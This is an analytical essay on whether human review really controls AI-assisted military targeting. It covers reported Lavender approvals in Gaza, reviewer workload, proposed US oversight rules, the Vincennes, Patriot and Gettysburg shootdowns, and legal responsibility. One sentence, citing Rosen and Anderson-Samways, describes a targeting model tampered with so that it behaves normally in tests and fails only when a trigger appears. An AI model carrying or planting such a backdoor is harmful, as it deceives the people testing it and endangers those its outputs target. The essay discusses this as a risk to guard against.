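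Lavender reportedly processed surveillance data on Gaza's 2.3 million inhabitants and rated, from 1 to 100, how likely each was to be active in the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Its developers had trained it on the characteristics of known members to find other people who shared them. Before the war, according to the same accounts, officers verified that a person was a senior operative, cross-checked the address and established when the person was at home, which took a great deal of work.

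The sources told +972 that intelligence staff made such checks only on samples of Lavender's list, and only for the first two weeks. They stopped when a sample showed that the list was 90 percent accurate. After that, the army reportedly treated the list as an order that needed no further checking. Staff reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male. One officer described handling dozens of targets a day and adding nothing except a stamp of approval.

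The army denies this. In a June 2024 statement, it described both systems as "merely tools" that help analysts cross-reference existing intelligence, and said that human analysts always identify the targets. It had earlier said that Lavender was a database, not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces could attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Some outside analysts think both sides may be partly right, because the army may have designed Lavender to store intelligence but staff came to use it to validate targets. There is no public record of review times that would settle the dispute.

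Checking the person's sex would not have caught most of the errors that matter, because a man whom Lavender wrongly linked to Hamas would pass. Reviewers also could not tell from the 90 percent accuracy found in the sample which names were wrong. The Guardian, with which the journalists shared their material, reported that Lavender at one point listed as many as 37,000 men. If one name in ten was wrong, up to 3,700 men would have been wrongly listed. The 90 percent estimate may also be imprecise. If the sample had contained 100 names and 90 were right, the true accuracy could plausibly have been anywhere from 83 to 94 percent.

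The number of targets does not appear to have made such short reviews unavoidable. The army reported attacking 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or one every 202 seconds. At that rate, nine reviewers on duty around the clock could have spent half an hour on each target. The real workload was larger because reviewers also had to assess candidates that forces never attacked. But even half an hour for each of 37,000 names would take 18,500 hours, or 30 eight-hour shifts each for about 77 people. Reviewing the whole list at 20 seconds per name would take about 206 hours.

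If the reports are right, the army could probably have reviewed the names more carefully by assigning more people or attacking more slowly. One source who defended the practice said that a junior militant was not worth the manpower and time, and that the army accepted the software's margin of error instead.

This fits the later explanation by Kahn and colleagues, who emphasize the confidence levels that commanders accepted. Those levels also determine the review workload. In the earlier example, the looser threshold lengthened the officer's list from 20 vehicles to 108, which would raise the review time from 10 hours to 54 at half an hour per vehicle. Kahn and colleagues' explanation and the claim about 20-second approvals may both be true.

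As well as identifying a person correctly, a reviewer must apply the rule that expected harm to civilians must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage a commander anticipates. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, warns that software used at speed can reduce this judgement to a calculation. Some forces already use a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", a number against which staff compare the expected civilian deaths. A reviewer can make this comparison in a few seconds, but needs longer to decide whether the deaths of a particular family would be excessive.

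Officers told +972 that the army had set limits in advance on how many civilians a strike could be expected to kill, at 15 or 20 for a junior militant at some points in the war. The army replied that it assesses each attack individually and does not carry out strikes when the expected harm is excessive.

### The September 2026 hearing

These arguments reached the US Congress on 16 September 2026. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), raises the issue of the erosion of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions. Witnesses at a Washington hearing that day warned that targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it, and that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Authenticating a target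 involves more than approving it, because the reviewer has to establish, for example, that a truck really is a launcher.

The commission's five listed witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university ethics centre. None represented the Pentagon or a company that makes the software. The hearing is therefore a good guide to the critics' case but not to how long American officers spend on a target. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) had already called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states agree on rules and safeguards.

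### Would a five-second minimum secure judgement?

In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, made a narrower proposal that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the minimum when a mission required it, but they would have to notify Congress. Defensive systems that cannot tolerate any delay would be exempt. Small Wars Journal (2026) quotes an argument for putting this in a statute, which is that the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise Pentagon directives without Congress.

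The group derives the five seconds from a laboratory study of how long drivers need to understand the traffic around an automated car and a Canadian technical report on identifying friendly and enemy forces in combat. It reads them as showing that people with less than about three seconds cannot form even a minimal picture of a situation, that their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds, and that more time after that adds little.

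The driving study is weak support for a rule about weapons. A driver looks at a familiar kind of scene and needs to know where the other cars are, so more time stops helping after seven seconds because there is little else to see. The officer has to decide whether somebody has mislabelled a truck. Five seconds isn't enough to open the intercept, read its date and call the patrol, and the officer's most useful checks begin after seven seconds.

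The proposal's five-second minimum is also hard to reconcile with the group's own account of the 2003 Patriot shootings. The group puts the time available in the Tornado case at under ten seconds, less than the 15 that Cummings and colleagues give, and argues that the difference between automatic and manual control becomes meaningless at ten seconds or less. A missile-defence system such as Patriot might also qualify for the exemption, in which case the rule would not apply to the best-known example of the problem.

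The second Patriot shooting shows that more time alone does not make human review effective. After the Tornado incident, the Army kept launchers on standby so that they could not fire until a person took a deliberate step. An officer later ordered the launchers to be ready, intending only to prepare them, and the system engaged automatically. He either did not know the order would do this or forgot under pressure. Another five seconds would have helped him only if something had warned him what the order would do.

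One person could meet the five-second minimum for each of a day's 1,000 targets in 83 minutes. The 20-second approvals reported in Gaza lasted four times the minimum, but the rule would not cover them because it applies to autonomous engagements, not to recommendations that a person approves. The law would also have to specify whether each target gets its own five seconds. If a single window covered 50 targets shown at once, the operator would have a tenth of a second for each.

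The default when the five seconds run out matters even more. If the weapon waits for approval, the rule creates consent mode and the officer can take as long as she needs, but if it fires unless she objects, she has only a very short veto. Americans for Responsible Innovation clearly prefers the first, since it wants systems that wait for a person to be the norm and full autonomy to be an exception that commanders must justify. That would be a real change, but it would come from requiring approval, which a law could do without specifying a number of seconds.

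The group calls time "necessary but insufficient" and does not claim that five seconds guarantees judgement. It also asks for training, displays that show the basis for a recommendation, and commanders who expect their staff to question the machine. It wants Congress to require that, before the Pentagon awards a contract, each system have a document listing gaps in the training data, known failures and unsuitable uses. An officer who already knows that the software performs poorly in snow, for example, does not have to find this out during the review.

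Another approach is to specify what the reviewer must do. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a July bill under which commanders would have to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for the first five years. Missile defence would be exempt here too. This comes much closer to authentication than a minimum time does, and it would cover decision support as well as autonomous weapons. Commanders would also have to provide enough staff for the checks or accept fewer targets. If finding a second source takes half an hour, checking 1,000 targets a day requires 21 people on duty around the clock. The requirement would still fail if the second source was an old report that the software had already used.

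A provision in the House version of the annual defence bill is broader but less demanding. It would require the Pentagon to issue guidelines for AI that recommends targets or engagements, or materially influences such decisions, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

### Who gets the time that software saves

Supporters of these systems argue that faster analysis can leave more time for scrutiny. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which Nadibaidze and colleagues quote, says AI can help people collect and analyse information faster and more widely, which may lead to better decisions and less risk to civilians. Dorsey also accepts that such tools can sometimes help protect civilians.

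The argument is easy to state in terms of the queue. Let *H* be the length of the officer's shift, *n* the number of cases she handles and *p* the time she spends preparing each one. The time left for judging each case is

$$j = \frac{H}{n} - p$$

Suppose a reviewer works 480 minutes. She used to spend 50 minutes per case collecting video and files and 10 minutes judging them, so she could handle eight cases. Software now cuts the collection time to two minutes per case.

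| Cases in the shift | Time to judge each case |
|---|---|
| 8 | 58 minutes |
| 40 | 10 minutes |
| 160 | 1 minute |

If the number of cases stays at eight, she has almost six times as long to think about each one. At 40 cases she is no worse off than before, and the force gets five times as many decisions. At 160 she has almost no time left for judgement, even though the software is as fast as in the first row. The supporters are right about what the software makes possible, but the benefit depends on the commander limiting the number of cases.

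There are good military reasons to choose a higher number. A launcher that the officer does not reach in time may fire on a town, and a force that decides more slowly than its enemy may lose. However, the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Losing the Loop* points out that confirming a new tool works in real conditions can at first offset the time it saves. If the officer has to spend 20 minutes per case verifying the output, she can still spend 38 minutes judging each of eight cases, but she no longer has time for 40.

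An Israeli colonel told The Jerusalem Post in October 2023 that AI had for the first time helped the army assemble new targets in Gaza faster than it could attack them. An army with more targets than it can strike can set aside the doubtful ones and spend longer reviewing the rest. But +972's sources said their superiors still judged them by how many targets they produced.

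## How errors are caught, stopped or missed

Error recovery means detecting a wrong recommendation or decision and stopping, correcting or limiting its effects. Suppose the truck at the top of an officer's target list belongs to a baker. Its roof rack looks like a launch rail from above, and the radio intercept in the file came from a launcher crew that drove away two weeks ago. People have five chances to recover from the error. The first is noticing that the intercept is old, and the last is making changes before the software scores another truck.

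### Five chances to catch a mistake

The first chance to catch an error comes before the software scores anything. If an analyst marks the intercept as expired, the truck goes back to about 23 percent. This requires a date on every record, someone responsible for removing old records, and a way for patrols to report what they have seen. Even a well-kept file cannot show what has changed since the last entry. Outdated intelligence, an error of this kind, is suspected in the strike on the girls' school at Minab in Iran.

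Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn in *AI Decision Support Systems* that outdated or corrupt data can lead directly to a wrong use of force even where a person is formally in control. They also consider sabotage, in which an enemy feeds false signals to a sensor or tampers with a model so that it behaves normally in tests and goes wrong only when a particular trigger appears. Correcting outdated or corrupt data would not reveal that kind of tampering with a model.

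The officer's own review is the second chance to catch an error. If she has the means to use her authority, she may notice that the truck has no antenna. But she cannot notice a launcher that the software left off the list, and if she has only the same video and intercept that the software used, she may well repeat its mistake.

After she approves the attack, it can still be stopped before the weapon arrives, but only if somebody keeps watching the truck and can reach the people firing, and they are using a weapon they can still stop. An aircraft that takes 20 minutes to arrive can turn back, but nobody can recall a shell. Watching works well for catching changes, such as a family walking up to the truck, but badly for catching a mistaken identity, because the truck looks exactly as it did when she approved the attack.

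Damage assessment is the fourth chance to catch an error. Analysts need images taken after the attack, and preferably an account from someone on the ground. If they check only whether the weapon hit and whether the target still works, they will record a mistaken strike on a bakery truck as a success, since a burnt truck can look much like a burnt launcher.

The last chance to act on a mistake is to change the software, the training or the procedure before the next case. Somebody has to find out why the mistake happened and have the power to make the change. This works only for mistakes that people have recognised. If the analysts recorded the baker's truck as a destroyed launcher, it might even go into the training data as a correct example.

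### How many errors get past three checks

Suppose that 80 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and that each goes through three checks before an attack. Each check catches 80 percent of the wrong ones and lets through the other fifth. If the checks are independent, the expected number of errors that survive all three is

$$80 \times 0.2^3 = 0.64$$

That is fewer than one, though there is still a 47 percent chance that at least one wrong target gets through.

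Now suppose that each check is as good as it was in the first calculation, but all three rely on the same faulty record and therefore miss the same cases. The first check catches 64 errors. The other 16 also pass the second and third checks, so 16 wrong targets survive, 25 times as many as before.

Most real arrangements will lie between these two. Perhaps ten of the 80 errors come from a record that misleads everybody, and the checks are independent for the other 70. For each check to catch 64 errors, it then has to catch about 91 percent of those 70. Together, the checks miss all ten errors from the misleading record and almost none of the others. The table also shows what happens if the force adds a fourth check, either another of the same kind or one that catches only half of all errors but draws on a separate source.

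| How the first three checks fail | Errors left after three checks | With a fourth check of the same kind | With a weaker check that uses a separate source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| Ten errors mislead all of them | 10.04 | 10.00 | 5.02 |
| All miss the same cases | 16 | 16 | 8 |

A patrol that spots only half of the software's mistakes is therefore more useful than another careful reader of the same file, unless the checks were already independent. This limits the benefit of Rosen and Anderson-Samways' recommendation that operators carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting cycle. If reviewers open the same record at each stage, the extra reviews add work but catch few additional errors.

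Checks also reject some correct recommendations. If each of three independent checks rejects 5 percent of the 920 correct ones, the force loses about 131 real targets. A commander who wants more checks has to accept this loss or find checks that are better at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones.

The calculation assumes that all three checks come before the attack. If the third is instead an equally good damage assessment afterwards, only two checks can prevent a wrong attack, and the expected number of wrong attacks rises fivefold, from 0.64 to 3.2. The assessment would find about 2.6 of these, but the people in or near the trucks would already be dead or injured. A drone supervisor who corrects a wrong label on a map a minute late has usually lost only a minute. When an act is irreversible, a late discovery can still prevent a second strike or the next mistake, but most of the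 benefit comes from checks made before the act.

### The Vincennes in 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus with about 290 people on board. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the ship's data tapes with what the crew remembered. The tapes show that the aircraft climbed steadily from take-off to 13,500 feet and sent only one transponder code, 6760, in a mode open to civil aircraft. The captain, however, heard reports that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards his ship.

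The F-14 label began with a reading on a separate device for interrogating transponders. Its operator selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by civil and military aircraft. The device did not follow the airliner automatically, and for almost 90 seconds it stayed set to the area near the runway. It probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground, transmitting a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The operator announced an F-14 to the control room.

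A petty officer falsely reported that the aircraft was descending, though his own console showed its altitude rising. Convinced that a fighter was attacking, he called out range and altitude whenever the voice channel was free, and by the end he was yelling. The captain's adviser on air warfare had the same figures on his console but passed the reports on without looking at them. The captain had his own display set to the Iranian gunboats he was fighting, and the large screens in front of him could not show altitude in real time. Two Navy medical specialists suggested that the petty officer had unconsciously distorted the data to fit what he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment".

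Several people could have stopped the engagement. One officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR" (commercial aircraft), and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge it. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, judged the aircraft no threat. The task force commander agreed to the engagement provided that the Vincennes warned the aircraft first, but he had no live data link and could not verify what the ship's crew told him, so his approval was not an independent check. The warnings also failed as a check. The airline pilot was busy with his climb and with air traffic control, so he probably was not listening to the distress frequency, and the Vincennes crew took his silence as a further sign of hostility.

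The captain first heard of a possible threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire, and General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, estimated that the captain really had less than a minute to decide. But the adviser needed only a glance at his console to find the error. Fogarty concluded that if the captain had relied solely on his ship's combat data system, he might not have fired.

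Aegis, the combat system, held the right altitude and code, but this does not mean that it had recognised an airliner. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the report that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, and that no sensor reading clearly ruled out an F-14. Kahn and colleagues therefore go further than the inquiry when they write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output. The people who mattered either misread the altitude and code or did not look at them. The Vincennes is a poor example of algorithm aversion, because the crew had not received any advice that they could reject.

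The senior officers disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. Crist thought that the last report of it might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it was decisive, since the aircraft was unidentified, heading for the ship and silent, and only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire. The inquiry therefore gives stronger evidence of where the information went wrong than of what difference correct information would have made.

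The first assessment after the shootdown repeated the mistake. Within half an hour the Vincennes reported that it had shot down an F-14, and more than nine hours later it still reported that the aircraft had been descending through 7,800 feet. The investigators found that altitude on the ship's tapes, but it was recorded 33 seconds after the missile struck, when the wreck was falling into the sea. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe had told the public that the plane was diving and outside its normal air corridor, and Fogarty's report contradicted him on both points. The investigators corrected the account using the tapes, with support from the Sides and from intelligence, none of which depended on what the Vincennes crew remembered.

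Fogarty's recommendations addressed the points at which the crew had lost information. He asked the Navy to consider putting altitude on the large screens and making the interrogation device follow a selected aircraft. He also wanted crews to practise in simulated battles with airliners flying through them.

### The Patriot batteries in 2003

In the Patriot shootings the classification was wrong, and the crews accepted it. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the official inquiry into the first shooting. The Patriot computer classified a Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar. Programmers had based the criteria on such missiles worldwide instead of the ones Iraq was known to have, and the criteria were broad enough to include a descending Tornado.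 The Patriot crew interrogated the aircraft's identification system, got no reply and fired, killing both men on board.

The identification check should have caught the mistake, but it failed on both the aircraft and the battery. The Tornado's equipment had a fault, most likely a loss of power that gave the aircrew no warning. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought the crew would probably have recognised the aircraft as friendly if they had had a wider picture of the airspace.

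The crew had about one minute to decide, much longer than the 15 seconds that Cummings and colleagues give for a veto in automatic mode. If they had waited, the software would probably have changed its classification as the aircraft's path changed. But their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

Ten days later a Patriot shot down the US Navy F/A-18. Operators at two batteries and a command centre all took it for an Iraqi missile, according to a 2004 Washington Post article in the AI Incident Database. An officer will naturally feel surer of an identification reported by three posts, but their agreement may add little independent evidence if all three use the same classification software, as Patriot units would.

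Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review for the Army Research Laboratory, counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units in that war. Nine were successes against ballistic missiles and two were these shootings, so 18 percent of the engagements hit friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, compared the nine missile engagements with about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. The batteries shot down about one aircraft for every 20,500 of those flights.

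Both figures are correct, and the second helps to explain the first. The board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If there were two million observations and crews fired by mistake in one out of every million, we would expect two shootings. An error rate that looks very low in a trial can therefore be far too high when nearly everything in the sky is friendly. The board found that operators trusted a largely automatic system with a design suited to heavy missile attacks, and it called for more operator involvement and control.

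People had seen both weaknesses before the war. Hawley found that operational tests had shown the software misclassifying aircraft, but that operators' training and procedures did not reflect this. The Defense Science Board reported that the identification system had performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. So the fifth check failed years before the crews used the system in the war. Hawley's team based its explanation on documents, interviews and observation of training. The explanation covers how the conditions arose, but does not reconstruct what each operator did.

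Human authority failed differently in the two cases. On the Vincennes, the instruments were largely right and the spoken reports were wrong, so an adviser who trusted his console would have caught the mistake. The Patriot crew went wrong by trusting a console that displayed the mistake. No general rule to trust machines more, or less, would have prevented both errors. The Vincennes crew needed an altitude reading and the Patriot crew needed a view of the wider airspace, because those sources did not share the error.

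### The Gettysburg and the minutes after launch

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s returning to their aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. The first crew ejected before a missile destroyed their jet. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship had identified the first jet as an anti-ship cruise missile fired by the Houthis in Yemen.

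This case shows that the time after launch may be of little use for stopping an error. *Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation, reports that the strike group's lawyer noticed the markings of friendly aircraft on what the staff had taken for a missile, and that a voice on the radio then said "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes after the first report, the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to hold or cease fire. The Gettysburg launched both missiles within about a minute, so an order at the end of those five minutes was too late to help either crew. An immediate order might have helped the second crew, but the published accounts do not establish whether it could have reached the ship in time.

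Earlier checks had failed. The staff believed the identification system and the data link between ships and aircraft were working, although both had broken down repeatedly in the preceding weeks. Observers on the Gettysburg thought all the friendly aircraft had landed. The ship had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter came in to land, and it had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also says the cruiser lacked "forceful backup", the Navy's term for crew members challenging a mistake firmly enough to stop it. The investigation concluded that the decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to the captain.

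The Navy says it has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the Aegis system and started 15 training initiatives. It also discovered that the identification fault was not confined to cruisers. The fifth check should lead to fixes and training like these, but the Navy has published no error rates that would show whether they worked.

### Taking over after long reliance

All these crews were at their posts when the error appeared. A person who has to take over from software after relying on it for a long time starts from a worse position. In *The Human Side of Automation*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) group the difficulties into loss of situation awareness and decay of skill. Situation awareness means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and being able to predict what will happen next. An officer who has only been approving recommendations may know that the truck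 is first on her list but not which roads lead to the warehouse or where her own patrols are.

In *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system (software that gives advice from stored rules) and studied what happened after it failed. People with low situation awareness then took longer to make decisions. How much awareness operators lost depended heavily on how much of the task they had controlled before the failure.

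*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments to see whether this holds more generally. According to Johnson's (2025) summary, more automation can improve routine performance and reduce workload, but it makes people less aware of the situation and worse at recovering from failures. The officer's commander would see the benefits every day but would notice the drawbacks only when the software failed.

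Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results carry over to real workplaces. They argue that complex systems are too unpredictable for researchers to deduce performance from this kind of data, and they would rather build principles from studies of the complex settings themselves. Findings on partly automated cars give some support to their caution. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some studies find drivers' workload departs from a healthy level, while others find it much the same as in manual driving. A headquarters can reasonably expect some loss when people take over, but it would have to measure how much with its own staff.

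The Patriot force offers evidence of lost skill from outside the laboratory. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that said officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of their skills for tracking all aircraft had "atrophied". Narrow training was at least partly to blame, so the briefing does not isolate the effect of automation. Hawley adds that the crews believed they were ready for combat because they performed the standard drills well, although nobody had tested them on confusing air traffic.

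Practice can reduce the problem if it includes failures. In a passage that Hawley quotes, the Defense Science Board recommended that Patriot crews train on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". For the officer, this could mean planting a few baker's trucks in her list, or having her spend a day finding launchers in raw video without the software. Her results would show how often she catches a mistake and how long she needs, which the force rarely has measurements of.

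### Recovery under advice, consent, veto and full autonomy

That measurement matters because the time she needs has to fit into the time she has. Let *n* be the time it takes her to notice that something is wrong, *u* the time to understand it and *s* the time to stop the attack. She can prevent the attack only if

$$n + u + s < W$$

where *W* is the time until it can no longer be stopped. Suppose she notices after 20 seconds that the truck has no antenna, spends 50 seconds reaching a patrol that knows the baker, and needs ten seconds to cancel. That comes to 80 seconds.

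| Mode | If she does nothing | If she needs 80 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | No fire order exists | She leaves the truck off the order |
| Consent | The completed order waits | She rejects the order |
| Veto, with a 60-second countdown | The gun fires | The gun has fired 20 seconds earlier |
| Full autonomy | The gun fires | She can stop only later shots |

Under advice and consent, *W* lasts until she decides, so a slow decision may lose an opportunity but won't let a wrong attack go ahead. She is more likely to notice an error under advice, because she has to look up the location and describe the target to fill in the order herself, and either step may raise a doubt. In the drone experiment by Rebensky and colleagues, people left more wrong labels uncorrected as the drones did more of the work.

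The delay that Endsley and Kiris observed is far more dangerous when the operator has only a veto, because a wrong attack goes ahead if she takes over too slowly. Under full autonomy, she cannot prevent the first mistake. If the same fault affects every target and the system fires every ten seconds, it will fire eight more shots while she works out what is happening. When the computer controlled the weapons, Hancock's pilots could similarly report the planted failure but not prevent it.

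Requiring a person's consent does not protect against errors, however, if that person confirms by habit. According to the British inquiry, the crew that shot down the Tornado launched the missile themselves and had a minute in which they could have waited. The F/A-18 was also shot down, but that case was closer to a veto, at least according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, which says the system fired automatically.

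Waiting can also be dangerous. If the object on the Patriot's radar really is an incoming missile, a crew that does nothing may lose the battery or the troops it protects, which is why designers made the system so automatic. The officer looking at a parked truck may let a launcher escape if she waits for the patrol to answer, but the delay seldom endangers her own headquarters.

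## Who answers for a wrong target

Suppose all five chances to catch the error fail, and the shell kills the baker beside his truck. Somebody must explain how the decision came about, and somebody must repair the harm, for example by compensating the family. Somebody may be legally liable for the decision, and somebody may deserve moral blame. These four responsibilities may fall to different people.

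After the Vincennes shot down the airliner, the US government explained the decision in Fogarty's published report, but no court held anyone liable. Families of the dead sued the government and several companies that helped build Aegis, and a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the 248 Iranians killed, without admitting liability. A reader of the report could reasonably divide the blame among the petty officer who called out a false descent, the adviser who did not look at his console and the captain who fired.

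### The law for operators, commanders, states and suppliers

The legal duty closest to the officer's daily work is to take feasible precautions. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, "those who plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The United States has not ratified the treaty but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time. If the truck is parked and a call to the patrol takes 50 seconds, the call is feasible. The duty also covers the staff who compiled the list and the commander who set the threshold, because they helped to plan the attack.

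Attackers should presume a site is civilian if there is any doubt, according to the University of Western Australia's *Six months into the US‑Iran war, will there be any accountability*. The protocol gives schools as an example, and the Pentagon's law-of-war manual has included a similar presumption since 2023. Neither sets a percentage that counts as doubt, so an officer looking at a score of 75 percent must decide for herself whether a one-in-four chance of error is too high.

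The International Commission of Jurists (2026) points out that failing to take precautions is itself unlawful. A state can therefore break the law through careless verification even if no individual has committed a crime.

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or civilian objects. The officer aimed at the truck on purpose, but she believed it was a rocket launcher. If that belief was honest, she did not intend to attack a civilian object and has probably committed no crime under the statute, even if she was careless.

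Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness, which means seeing a serious risk and taking it anyway, is enough for guilt. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that it could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. Judges at the International Criminal Court have generally required awareness that the result will follow in the ordinary course of events. *Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes* (Cox, 2021) questions whether the tribunals' decisions establish recklessness as a general standard in customary law. Different courts might therefore reach different verdicts on an officer who noticed that the intercept was two weeks old and approved the attack anyway.

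A known error rate makes it harder to decide who answers for a wrong target. If a list is 90 percent accurate, as a sample of Lavender's names reportedly was, each attack is probably on the right person. But if the errors are independent, a commander who approves 100 attacks has about one chance in 38,000 of being right every time (0.9 to the power of 100). He can be almost certain that some attacks will hit the wrong people, without knowing which ones. Criminal trials usually examine particular attacks, and no international court has tried a case that depended on a targeting system's error rate. Somebody measured this rate and accepted it, which weakens a commander's defence that every war involves mistakes.

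A commander can also be liable for crimes by subordinates. Under the Rome Statute, he is liable if he knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that forces under his effective control were committing or about to commit crimes, and he failed to take reasonable steps in response. The Yugoslav tribunal used a narrower test, under which the information available to the commander had to give him reason to know. Both tests require a crime by a subordinate. An officer who made an honest mistake did not commit one, and software cannot. A prosecutor would then have to show that the commander's own decisions, such as employing too few reviewers, amounted to a crime.

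A state is responsible for what its armed forces do in war and owes compensation for violations, whether or not anyone can prove what an individual intended. But victims have difficulty finding a court that will hear their claims, because states generally have immunity in one another's courts.

Suppliers face the least legal risk, at least in the United States. In *Koohi*, the court reasoned that Congress had excluded combat from the ordinary duty of care and that claims against the companies would undermine that exclusion. A supplier's employees could be accomplices if they knowingly helped with a war crime, but selling software that sometimes mislabels a truck falls far short of that. The military might have a contract claim against the supplier, but that would not compensate the baker's family.

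### One wrong truck under four arrangements

The law of state responsibility applies the same way whether the officer's software advises her or fires by itself. This difference mainly affects which individual's conduct investigators would examine.

| Mode | What the officer did | What investigators would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Chose the truck and wrote the fire order | Did she do everything feasible to verify the target? |
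| Consent | Confirmed an order that the software had filled in | The same, and did the form show how old the intercept was? |
| Veto | Did not stop the attack before the countdown ended | Could she have checked the target in time, and who set the countdown? |
| Full autonomy | Had no part in choosing the truck | Was it lawful to activate the weapon against these types of target, in this area and for this long? |

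Advice and consent are legally almost identical, since the officer decides on the attack in both, but they would leave different evidence. Under advice, her own entries show that she looked up the location and described the target. A completed form that she confirmed under consent could mean that she checked everything or nothing.

Under a veto system, her part in the attack is failing to stop it. The protocol also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. In the earlier example, she needed 80 seconds to discover the mistake, but the gun fired after 60. Nobody can fairly fault her for missing a deadline she could not meet, so the inquiry should focus on whoever decided that 60 seconds were enough and that the gun should fire by default.

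Full autonomy is the arrangement most likely to leave nobody who can be convicted of a crime, because nobody forms an intention about this particular truck. The person who activated the weapon might be liable for using it recklessly, or the state for failing to take precautions, but a charge of intentionally attacking a civilian object would be very hard to prove unless that person knew what the weapon would do.

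In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, Villar argues that advisory and autonomous systems can undermine human judgement to a similar degree. People who set the terms for an autonomous weapon cannot foresee the circumstances in which it will apply them. With advisory systems, the software selects the features that matter and presents a finished target, so the person who authorises the attack lacks the context to assess whether it is lawful. Villar accepts that tools which only display information leave room for that judgement.

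This is a good legal objection to treating a human signature as proof of care. But Villar's comparison depends on operators being unable to recover the context, and whether they can varies with the system and working conditions. An officer who can open the video and call a patrol can still make her own assessment, while a reviewer with 20 seconds for each name probably has too little time to do so.

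### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harmful outcome for which no person meets the usual conditions of responsibility. Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He started from the common view that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and know enough to predict its behaviour. Programmers of older machines met both conditions because they wrote the rules. A machine that learns can change its own rules while in use, so neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept harms for which it cannot justly hold anyone responsible.

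Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender, and considered who could be to blame. The programmers may have warned that the machine could attack the wrong people, and they could not foresee its choices once it had learned from experience. The commander ordered the mission but did not choose the victims. The machine chose them, but nobody can meaningfully punish it. Sparrow held that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for the deaths it causes, and concluded that using such a weapon would be unethical.

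A common reply is that those who deploy a system remain responsible because they chose to use something they could not predict. Someone who releases a dangerous dog in a playground cannot escape blame by saying the dog chose whom to bite. Marcus Schulzke, in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013), pointed out that armies already share responsibility, since commanders answer for setting the conditions in which soldiers make their own choices. Developers, commanders and political leaders could share responsibility for a weapon in the same way.

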